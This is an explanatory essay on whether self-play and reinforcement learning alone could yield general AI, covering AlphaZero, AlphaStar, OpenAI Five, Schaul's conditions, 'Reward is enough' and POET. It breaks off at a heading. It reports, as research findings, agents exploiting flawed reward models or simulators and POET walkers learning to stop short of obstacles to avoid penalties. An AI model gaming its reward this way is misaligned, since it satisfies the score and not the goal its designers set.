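# Whether general AI can be trained by self-play and reinforcement learning alone, and what its need for training implies for AGI timelines

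## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Its most famous successes are in games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. If practice alone can make a program better than any human at Go, it might also produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

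Sceptics reply that Go is a poor guide to training general AI. They argue that a general system needs varied training, that no game is varied enough, and that richer training environments are hard to build. Some infer that AGI must be a long way off. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which version of the claim they mean, and the versions are easy to confuse.

### Reward, self-play and pre-training

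Researchers call the learner an agent. The environment it trains in consists of the situations it can meet, the actions it can take, the results of those actions, and the reward. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the example of chess, where the board position is the state, a move is an action, and a win brings a positive reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time.

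A toy game shows the mechanics. Ten counters lie on a table, two players take turns to remove one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The program keeps one number V(n) for each pile size n, its estimate of the chance that the player about to move will win. An empty table counts as 0, since the player facing it has lost, and every other entry starts at 0.5. When a game ends, the program goes back over the piles each player faced and moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards that player's result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

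V(n) ← V(n) + 0.1 × (result − V(n))

On its turn the program normally leaves the pile with the lowest V, but it occasionally moves at random in case its estimates are wrong. The values for small piles settle first. V(1) and V(2) climb towards 1, because the player to move can clear the table. V(3) then falls, because either move leaves the opponent a winning pile. Once 3 is bad, 4 and 5 become good and 6 becomes bad. Eventually the program plays perfectly, leaving a multiple of three whenever it can, without having been given that rule. Its list of numbers is a small value function. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, describes a value function in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) as the agent's intuitive sense of how well it is doing.

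Self-play is reinforcement learning in which an agent practises against copies or past versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition. In a two-player game the opponent is most of the environment, so an agent that acts as its own opponent supplies its own training, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. Its opponent gets stronger as it does, and it never runs out of games. Researchers now use self-play far beyond board games. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SSR, a method in which a single model alternately plants bugs in software and repairs them.

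If the toy game is changed so that players may take up to three counters, the winning rule becomes "leave a multiple of four". Facing seven counters, the trained program takes one and leaves six, which loses to a good opponent. It should have taken three. Another million games under the old rules would not help. The program lacks transfer, meaning better performance on tasks it did not train on. Its training also had poor coverage, meaning that it included only a small part of the situations the program would later face. Sample efficiency is a separate matter, the amount of skill a learner gets from a given amount of experience. A person who reasons backwards from the last counter can solve either version without playing a game.

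Language models instead start with pre-training, in which they learn to predict very large amounts of mostly human text. The result is called a base model. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which a verifier (a program, another model or a person) checks whether each attempt succeeded. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) credit training on human data with a "sweeping level of generality", since a single model can handle tasks from poetry to physics. Training on board games has not produced a model with a similar range.

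### The argument in four steps

Laid out as premises, the sceptical argument runs like this:

1. A general system needs enough training, in breadth as well as in amount.
2. Self-play supplies an unlimited amount, but only the breadth of its game.
3. An environment as broad as the world is hard to build.
4. The missing training must therefore come from elsewhere, and getting it takes time.

The point about breadth is the least controversial. One commenter on Hobson's *A Data limited future* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that self-play yields "literally limitless amounts of data", and another added that this applies only to things one can efficiently simulate or practise. Clune (2019) had already observed in *AI-GAs* that no amount of self-play at Go would produce an agent able to drive or write poetry. Games are also unusually easy to practise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023)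 point out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that a computer can make a move and work out who won with almost no computation.

In the same discussion, Hobson uses engineering design to explain why a broader environment is so hard to build. The simulator has to be broad enough to contain the designs an engineer might consider, accurate enough that what works inside it works outside, and light enough on computation to run millions of blind attempts. Meeting any one of these requirements tends to make the others harder to meet. A worse problem is that training against a simulated score favours any design that exploits the simulator's mistakes, whereas a human engineer steers towards the regions where the simulation is reliable, so errors that an engineer could tolerate may ruin the training.

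Researchers have looked for alternatives to building everything by hand. One is an open-ended environment, which keeps producing new tasks that the agent can still learn. Another is a world model, a simulator learned from data that predicts the results of an action. If either works well enough, the third premise becomes much weaker.

The opening premise is weak at the word "enough", because the amount of training required depends on the agent. An agent that transfers well needs fewer environments, and one with high sample efficiency needs less time in each. The final premise conflates training that comes from elsewhere with training that is slow to get. Human text came from elsewhere, but people had already written it by the time anyone wanted to train on it. To argue that AGI will arrive late, the sceptic has to show that the training still missing is also new, slow to gather and hard to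 gather in parallel.

### Three different claims

Someone who says that self-play will not lead to AGI may mean one of three things. The first is that self-play in a game is too narrow. The second is that bootstrap reinforcement learning is impractical in any environment, because an agent starting from nothing would need too much experience or a world that nobody can build. Bootstrap reinforcement learning here means that a system improves on experience it generates itself, with little or no human data. The third is that reinforcement learning falls short even when it starts from a base model already trained on human text.

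These need different evidence. A Go program's inability to hold a conversation confirms that games are narrow, but it is not evidence about an agent in a far richer simulated world or a language model practising on programming problems. The success of language models shows that human text is a convenient source of breadth, but not that an agent would fail without it, since developers who have the text have had little reason to pay for the alternative. If reinforcement learning made a base model much better at algebra but no better at running a business, that would count against reinforcement learning on top of human data, at least as carried out in that case, but it would leave open what a different kind of environment could do.

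If reinforcement learning fails with the help of human data, it may still succeed without it, because human data can hold a learner back. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who are not optimistic about AGI, note that in games, self-play from scratch has beaten training on even the largest collections of human play.

The claims also differ in what they imply for timelines. The narrowness of Go doesn't delay AGI, because nobody expects to reach AGI by playing more Go. The impracticality of starting without human data would matter to a developer whose plans depended on doing so. Only a shortfall in reinforcement learning on top of human data directly concerns the method that the leading developers use, and the length of the delay would depend on what is missing.

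### Three conditions for self-improvement

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, by the Google DeepMind researcher Schaul (2024), offers a standard for judging all of these cases. It describes a closed system, which receives no new information from outside. The system contains an agent whose outputs influence what it learns from next. An observer outside the system measures the agent's performance but cannot send the results back in, so the agent has to learn from an internal substitute for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that such an agent can master any desired capability if three conditions hold.

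The first is informative and aligned feedback. Feedback is aligned if the internal score keeps matching what the observer cares about, even after long training against it. It is informative if the score is not too rare, too noisy or too late to learn from. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behaviour but has no way to correct the feedback itself.

The next requirement is broad enough coverage. A self-improving agent largely determines its own training data, so it can get stuck in a narrow range of behavior. Good feedback does not prevent this, because a scorer can rank only what the agent tries. This is why the agent in the toy game occasionally makes a random move.

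The last condition is sufficient capacity and resources, meaning a large enough model, enough memory and enough training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). Schaul is not very worried about this condition, because reinforcement learning has repeatedly worked once researchers scaled it up, and today's limits are temporary if computing power keeps growing.

Counters and Go both meet the conditions. The rules determine exactly who won, play can reach the positions that matter, and the remaining question is how much computing is needed. General intellectual work fails on feedback, because nobody has a rule that scores it. In 2024, Schaul reviewed the ways of training language models and found none whose feedback would be adequate for a closed system. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but the score is a poor match for the model's later uses and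 cannot reach beyond the data. Human judgements are aligned by definition, but asking for them means the system is no longer closed. Using a second model trained to imitate those judgements closes it again, but the agent can then learn to exploit the imitation.

Schaul's remedy is for the agent to play many games instead of one. Here, a "language game" is a set of rules, expressible in code, for an exchange in words between one or more players, with a score at the end. Debate and negotiation are examples. A single scoring rule for all uses of language may be unattainable, but a narrow game can have a reliable one, and a large enough collection of narrow games would widen coverage. The agent might eventually write its own games. Schaul concedes that choosing and inventing games has no well-defined score, and that nobody knows whether substitutes such as the agent's rate of learning would be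 good enough. The earlier difficulty therefore recurs as a shortage of good games.

Mathematics is the most favorable case for the claim. Schaul sketches a closed system that proves theorems, adds useful intermediate results to its own list of targets and continues until it reaches the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem at the time. A proof checker supplies the reward. Schaul adds that this avoids most of the feedback problem, and that few other subjects have anything like a proof checker.

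Schaul also says plainly that the paper does not consider near-term feasibility. His argument is about what is possible in principle, so one can accept all of it and still expect AGI to arrive late. The condition he worries about least may be the one that determines when AGI arrives.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

The boldest case for the other side is "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. It hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the paper's example of an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, the agent may have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and perhaps found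 a company. The reward is trivial, and the abilities come from the difficulty of getting more of it. Go is a smaller example. According to *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides on the paper, earlier researchers had treated shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, while AlphaGo acquired all of them together by pursuing wins.

This denial of the sceptical argument is conditional. In the passage that TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021) quotes, reward maximisation should yield AGI if the agent's stream of experience is "sufficiently rich". The outcome therefore depends on the environment, which is where the sceptics had located the problem. According to the McGill slides, the natural world is rich enough and some simulated worlds may be, but most of those used in reinforcement-learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough". Sutton narrowed the thesis further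 in the AIhub interview, saying that reward is enough to specify the problem and that the paper is not about how to solve it. Someone could fully accept "Reward is enough" and still think that the solution needs a century of experience.

In the main published reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that learning from reward can produce a good deal, including knowledge, imitation and the basic use of language, but they object to the reward being a scalar, a single number. Real agents have several conflicting goals, and adding them up with fixed weights can rule out a balanced option. Suppose three courses of action score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. Many people would choose the third, but no choice of weights will select it, because with weights w and 1 − w it always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. They also think that scalar reward limits transfer.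 An agent that has seen only the combined number has no basis for adapting when the priorities change, whereas one that tracked each goal separately could adjust almost at once.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that although evolution may optimise only reproductive success, the animals it has produced are driven by hunger, thirst, pain and social attachment, which operate on different timescales. Defenders of the scalar view can answer that this is how a single outer objective gives rise to many inner ones. Vamplew and colleagues grant that an artificial agent might develop such inner goals, but think it more practical for designers to build them in from the start. They also warn that an agent willing to do anything to get pebbles would be unsafe.

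A designer could make the balanced option the best one by rewarding the smaller of the two totals instead of a weighted sum. But then the reward depends on everything the agent has done so far, while the standard mathematics usually uses a reward that depends only on the present state and action, known as a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks no such reward exists, and gives efficient procedures for finding one when it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) adds that a scalar reward cannot express goals that can't be compared with one another. These limits on what a reward can specify concern feedback, in Schaul's terms. They leave open whether an agent could get broad enough experience, or how soon.

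Silver and Sutton, two of the four original authors, have since predicted that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience". The word "predominantly" allows for initial training on human text. Their forecast contradicts the view that reinforcement learning on top of human data will fall short, but it could come true even if training from scratch proved impractical.

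## Go, chess and StarCraft: what self-play needed and what it produced

Much of the optimism about learning from experience comes from Go, where DeepMind removed human games from its program's training and ended up with a stronger player. The same method then worked for chess and shogi. It was harder to apply to video games. DeepMind used human data again for StarCraft II, and OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program without human games but gave it other kinds of help.

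### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, describes how the program first learned to predict human moves from a database of millions, then improved by playing against itself. A sceptic could reasonably say that self-play had only refined existing human knowledge.

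AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), learned Go without any human games. It started from the rules and random moves, and it beat the previous best AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about 19 a second, and was ready to overtake its predecessor after 36 hours.

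AlphaGo Zero still had some help specific to Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, so DeepMind turned each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forwards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped this step and used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind kept the same settings for all three games, except that it scaled the random noise in move selection to the typical number of legal moves.

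### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position s, the network produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The list p gives a probability for each possible move, as a first guess at what to play. The number v estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

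Before each move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play far more than unpromising ones. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a path of moves from the current position, favouring moves to which the network assigns high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that have rarely been tried in earlier simulations. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search adds that estimate to the averages for the moves that led there. The proportions of simulations that began with each available move form a second list of probabilities, π.

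Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search shows that the first move loses a piece a few moves later, and it ends with 200, 560 and 40 simulations on the three moves, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The same network now produces a better move because the search uses its evaluations of the positions each move leads to, as well as of the position on the board. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions also helps, since the network's errors tend to cancel out. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the true result, so the search adds information that the network did not contain.

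The program chooses moves for both sides in this way, with some added randomness. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises bad forecasts of the result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, it equals 0.8², or 0.64.

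The term −πᵀ log p compares p, the network's initial probabilities, with π, the probabilities produced by the search. It multiplies each probability in π by the logarithm of the corresponding probability in p, adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the example it is about 1.09, and its minimum, reached when p matches π exactly, is about 0.75. Reducing the term trains the network to produce, without searching, probabilities closer to those the search produced after 800 simulations.

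The term c‖θ‖² penalizes large weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the network less likely to fit peculiarities of the particular games it was trained on.

The updated network then plays the next games. Because its first guesses are better, the search spends fewer simulations on bad moves and looks further along the good ones, which gives the network a better π to learn from. AlphaZero doesn't need an expert to imitate because the network combined with search usually plays better than the network alone, so the network can learn to imitate that combination.

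DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Games per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | about 1,360 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | about 560 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | about 170 |

The chess rate, about 1,360 games a second, is 44 million games divided by the 32,400 seconds in nine hours. It is plausible because a search took about 40 milliseconds in chess, so a game of 80 or 90 moves would last three or four seconds, and 5,000 chips playing one game each would finish well over a thousand games a second. One chip would have needed about five years to play all 44 million games, and a person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years.

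AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match after training, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings. In shogi it beat the program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and in Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. DeepMind had trained another version of AlphaGo Zero for much longer, so that result doesn't show that AlphaZero was the stronger Go program.

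### What board games made easy

Several features of board games made this possible:

- The rules exist as exact code. AlphaZero's search uses them to work out the position after every move it considers.
- A new game starts instantly, and thousands can run at once. A lost game costs nothing except computation.
- There is no doubt about who won, so the program needs no human judge.
- The opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and gets little information about which moves were better than others, whereas games between equals go both ways.

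It also helped that AlphaZero faced the same board, pieces and rules in its matches as in its training.

DeepMind's later program MuZero learned a world model of each game and used it in its search in place of the rules. But it still needed a real simulator to produce the games it learned from, as *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) points out. It also needed input and output formats designed separately for Go, chess and shogi. A single format was enough for 57 Atari video games because the software that runs them presents them all in the same way.

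MuZero therefore had to play the game a great many times instead of having the rules written into its search. This difference matters little for a computer game, because the machine that runs the game has to contain the rules anyway. It would matter more where no one can write down the rules but a machine can still practise, such as on a street, although practice there is slow and mistakes are harmful. MuZero still needed a reward, a way to start again and, in board games, a suitable opponent.

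### AlphaStar and the need for human games

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act in real time and see only part of what the opponent is doing. A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. The winner is as clear as in chess, and the game comes with its own simulator. Even so, DeepMind did not train its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, from scratch.

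*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how AlphaStar first learned to predict human players' actions from 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22% of the rankings. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of human players, and reinforcement learning started from that version.

Exploration made it difficult to learn StarCraft from scratch. A program that has learned to fight competently with ground units might do better with aircraft once it can use them well, but its first clumsy attempt to build them makes it lose more often, so training makes it less likely to try again. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to carry out a long and precise series of actions by chance. A Go program can test an idea by placing one stone, whereas an idea in StarCraft may be a plan that takes several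 minutes to carry out and fails if any part of it is missing.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept using human data during reinforcement learning. They penalised AlphaStar for drifting too far from its imitation of human players, and sometimes rewarded it for following the order in which a particular human had constructed buildings and units. They also tested training without these aids in smaller experiments, on one map with one type of match. The version with all the aids reached a rating of 1,540, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0. A version that began with imitation but had neither the penalty nor the extra rewards reached 1,020. The version without any human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "Very Easy" computer opponent.

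This is some of the best evidence that learning without human data can be impractical even with a perfect simulator. But it comes from one training method limited to ten billion steps, so a better way of exploring might change the result.

The human matches were also a small part of AlphaStar's total experience. At ten minutes each, 971,000 matches add up to about 18 years of play, while self-play added thousands of years. In the terms of the sceptical argument, the human matches were valuable for coverage, because they showed the program which of the countless possible strategies were worth practising.

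### Why AlphaStar needed a league of opponents

StarCraft also exposed a weakness in playing only against oneself, because its strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A rock-paper-scissors program that favours rock and practises only against itself will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, so the program seems to be improving even though it is repeating the same three strategies.

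One remedy is to play against all earlier versions instead of just the latest, so that a new strategy has to beat the old ones as well. But if the program chooses among them with equal probability, it wastes many matches on opponents it already beats every time. Vinyals and colleagues made difficult opponents more likely to appear. One of their formulas weights each opponent by (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the program's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the formula favours hard ones. With p set to 2, opponents that the program beats 100%, 80% and 50% of the time get weights of 0, 0.04 and 0.25. If these are the only three, the program never meets the easiest and plays about 86% of its matches against the hardest.

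They also trained some agents mainly to find other agents' weaknesses. The full system, called a league, had three main agents, one for each of the game's races (the factions players choose between). Three "main exploiters" looked for ways to beat the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the league could counter. An exploiter did not have to play well overall. If it found a surprise attack that worked, the main agents had to learn to stop it. By the end, they had saved almost 900 different players in the league.

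Plain self-play did better in the smaller experiments than this might suggest. It earned a rating of 1,519, nearly the same as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and matches against difficult past opponents. But the plain self-play agent forgot more, so it could be strong against most opponents and still lose to a strategy it had once been able to beat. It won 46% of the time on average against whichever of its own past versions gave it the most trouble, compared with 71% for the mixture.

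AlphaStar's final agents reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. They played the full game, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could view at once. The matches were anonymous, so opponents could not study AlphaStar and return with a plan to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not measure how well it would have done against opponents who had prepared for it.

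### How many years did AlphaStar practise?

AlphaStar's league trained on an estimated 23,000 years of self-play at normal game speed, well below the widely repeated figure of 60,000. Vinyals and colleagues do not give a total in years, so this estimate comes from their description of the training. Each of the 12 agents trained on 16,000 simultaneous matches for 44 days, which is 16,000 × 44 ÷ 365, or about 1,900 years per agent.

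The rate at which the agents learned provides a check. The system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, and in matches against people AlphaStar waited an average of 0.37 seconds between observations. If the interval was similar in training, each agent processed about 2,200 years of play, or about 27,000 years for all twelve. Only half of this may have been new play, because the system used each piece of experience twice. A total of 60,000 years would require the matches to run at about 2.6 times normal speed, which is unlikely given the processing rate. The published details support a figure closer to 20,000.

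Another common figure, 200 years, comes from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of an earlier version that played one race on one map. Each of that version's agents got up to 200 years of play in 14 days of training. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) gives the same figure for the final version, but that version trained for 44 days, and 200 years looks far too low even for one of its agents.

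The number of years of practice matters less for timelines than it may seem, because a program can play many matches at once. AlphaStar fit centuries of practice into six weeks this way. The amount of practice needed for a given game can also fall. *SCC*, a later project, produced a StarCraft II program that beat top professionals with about a tenth of the computation AlphaStar used.

### OpenAI Five: no human games, but plenty of human help

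OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters try to destroy a building in each other's base. Matches last about 45 minutes, and much of the map is hidden, as in StarCraft. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, without having it imitate human matches. The program played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the other 20%.

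This only appears to contradict the lesson of AlphaStar, because OpenAI's researchers had put their own knowledge of the game into the reward. A program that learned only from wins and losses would have to work out which of about 20,000 decisions in a match had mattered. OpenAI Five also received rewards for events during the match, such as collecting resources, and penalties for others, such as losing a hero. The team drew up the list at the start of the project from its members' experience of Dota, and found these signals important for successful training.

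The intermediate rewards probably mattered more because the program gave little weight to the distant future. Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead it effectively looked with the formula H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the game time between decisions and γ is the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. With T = 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. Longer horizons improved play, but the longest they tried were 6 to 12 minutes, much shorter than a match.

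OpenAI also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes and could not use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written code decided which items to buy and in what order. The program received the game state as lists of numbers instead of an image of the screen, because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation required.

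Within those limits it played extremely well. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for several days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human players abandoned 3,140 of those games, but it still won 99% of the others, losing to 29 teams.

OpenAI Five shows that a program can master a long, complicated video game without studying human play. It still relied on human knowledge, because OpenAI's researchers specified which events it should pursue. DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaStar examples of good strategies. Both kinds of help gave each program intermediate goals long before it could have discovered a winning plan. AlphaZero needed neither, because even random play in a board game soon reaches positions where a better move makes a difference, and its search could use the exact rules to look ahead.

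OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months in which the researchers kept changing the program and the game's publisher kept changing the game. The researchers then trained a new version from scratch on the finished setup. It took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the original. The first run could not have been that short because the team was still learning what to build, so estimates of training time based on a finished environment leave out the time needed to develop it.

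### Does a narrow network mean a narrow method?

The skill these systems learned in one game was of little use outside it. DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go. The chess network takes in an eight-by-eight board and chooses among 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network takes in a nineteen-by-nineteen board and chooses among 362, so neither could process the other's positions. Even within StarCraft, AlphaStar had a different main agent for each race.

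OpenAI Five carried its skill from one version of Dota to the next. Whenever the game or the program changed, Berner and colleagues copied the old network into a new one that behaved as similarly as possible, then continued training. They did this more than twenty times, and once moved to a new version of the game only eight days before playing Team OG. But the versions shared most of their content, and the network needed further practice after each change. The agent also levelled off below the one they later trained from scratch, so carrying old habits forward held it back somewhat.

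"AlphaZero" can mean a particular chess-playing network or the procedure that trained it. The sceptic is right that such networks are narrow, but the same procedure also produced equally capable players of shogi and Go with almost no adjustment. By contrast, Lyre points out that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, relied on the programmed expertise of chess grandmasters and could only play chess. To build a Go player, its makers would have had to start again with different experts.

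Soemers and colleagues extended the procedure by connecting Polygames, software that trains players much as AlphaZero does, to Ludii, a collection of more than 500 games written in a common language. Ordinarily a programmer has to code each new game's rules and decide how to present its positions and moves to the network. Their system works this out from Ludii's description of the game. They tried it only in short training runs and did not produce a champion-level player for every game, but they removed much of the human work of moving from one board game to another. DeepMind's AlphaProof has since applied the same general approach to mathematics, with a proof checker in place of the rules of chess.

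DeepMind (2019) expected AlphaStar's techniques to apply to "many other domains". Vinyals and colleagues say that the basic learning algorithm can run in any reinforcement-learning environment and the league in any multiplayer one, but that imitation works only where there are many human demonstrations to learn from. Rewarding the program for following human strategies also took expert knowledge of StarCraft, because someone had to decide what counts as a strategy.

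Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve "any zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that can run as hundreds of thousands of simultaneous copies. That includes a huge number of possible games but excludes most paid work. Designing a bridge or settling a dispute between colleagues is not a contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and nobody can run either a hundred thousand times at once. Lyre calls AlphaZero "potentially generalizable" but still far from AGI, because its designers have to specify the goal.

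A method can also apply to many games without producing a general agent. Running AlphaZero's procedure on every game in Ludii would produce 500 specialized networks. Each would start with random weights and learn nothing from the others, and each new game would require another network. Extending that approach to all intellectual work would mean building an environment for every task, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. The alternative is to train a single network in many environments, in the hope that skills from one will help it in the next. DeepMind tried this in XLand, where programs both generate and play the games.

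## XLand, Genie 3 and SIMA 2: attempts to build open-ended environments

Self-play improves the opponent but leaves the board and the rules the same. If practice in a fixed game teaches only that game, one response is to let the game change. Clune, who had ruled out the idea that self-play at Go could teach a system to drive or write poetry, argued for this in 2019.

Clune expected that building a long series of increasingly rich environments by hand would be slow and expensive. The designers would also have to present them in the right order, which requires knowing what each agent is ready to learn next. Clune proposed that a learning algorithm should instead generate the environments, their rewards and their order. This was part of a larger programme, "AI-generating algorithms", in which machine learning would also design the agent's neural network and its method of learning. Clune thought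 generating environments was the hardest and least studied of the three tasks.

Clune preferred to keep generating varied challenges with no final target, hoping that general intelligence would eventually appear as the solution to some of them. He argues that measuring intelligence and rewarding the generator for environments that raise the score would fail, and borrows the example of trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so there is no basis for selection. Rewarding progress on a measure can also exclude the work that leads to a breakthrough. The microwave oven came out of work on radar, which a programme that rewarded devices for heating food slightly faster would not have funded.

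### What counts as open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of a system that produces a series of artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are both novel and learnable.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. Novelty means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

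for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that seeing more of the series always helps:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The E stands for an average over chance. Suppose someone who has seen ten artifacts would predict the 20th with an error of 0.3 and the 50th with an error of 0.8. The error grows with distance, as novelty requires. If the same person can predict the 50th with an error of 0.4 after seeing forty, the series is also learnable. A television showing static fails the novelty test, because once the viewer knows what static is like, no later frame is harder to predict than any other. If the television instead keeps jumping to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability test, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

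Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to AlphaGo by treating each successive version of its policy as an artifact. These versions are novel to human experts because they win with moves that professionals would rarely play. They are also learnable, since people who study AlphaGo's games do better against it. Further training produces versions that beat even those people. AlphaGo therefore counts as open-ended, although it can only play Go.

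So the definition requires continuing surprise but not breadth. Hughes and colleagues accept this and say that this kind of self-play cannot discover new science by itself. They classify language models trained on a fixed dataset as general but not open-ended, because an observer who had fully learned the data could no longer be surprised. Answering the sceptic would require an environment that is both general and open-ended.

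In practice, the word "always" also needs a limit. The program that learned to take counters from a table stops producing anything new once it plays perfectly, and Go must eventually stop yielding anything new too, because it has a finite number of positions. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by describing some systems as open-ended only up to a certain time.

### POET: obstacle courses that change with the walker

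Clune's group had already tried the idea on a small scale. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a two-dimensional world in which a simulated two-legged robot walks across rough ground. A few numbers define each course by setting the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the stairs, and the roughness of the surface. A small neural network controls the robot's hips and knees.

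POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, and then keeps doing three things:

- It copies an existing course and randomly changes some of its numbers.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. POET keeps a new course only if the course's first walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, since a lower score suggests the course is too hard and a higher score suggests it is too easy. POET allows at most 20 active courses at once and removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

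The developers then took some hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimisation method. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged hills and 13.6 on tall stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. Making the ground steadily more like the target course worked better. With as much computation as POET had used, this gradual approach often reached the easiest class of target but not the harder ones. The walkers that succeeded had sometimes picked up a useful skill on a different course, and nobody had known in advance which course that would be.

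The comparison somewhat favours POET, because the developers tested the other methods on courses that POET had already solved. They point out that this is hard to avoid with a system that has no preset target. POET also needed a lot of computation for the skills it taught. One run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or seven years on a single core, and produced robots that could cross gaps and stumps. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up paper, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

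### XLand: 700,000 games for one agent

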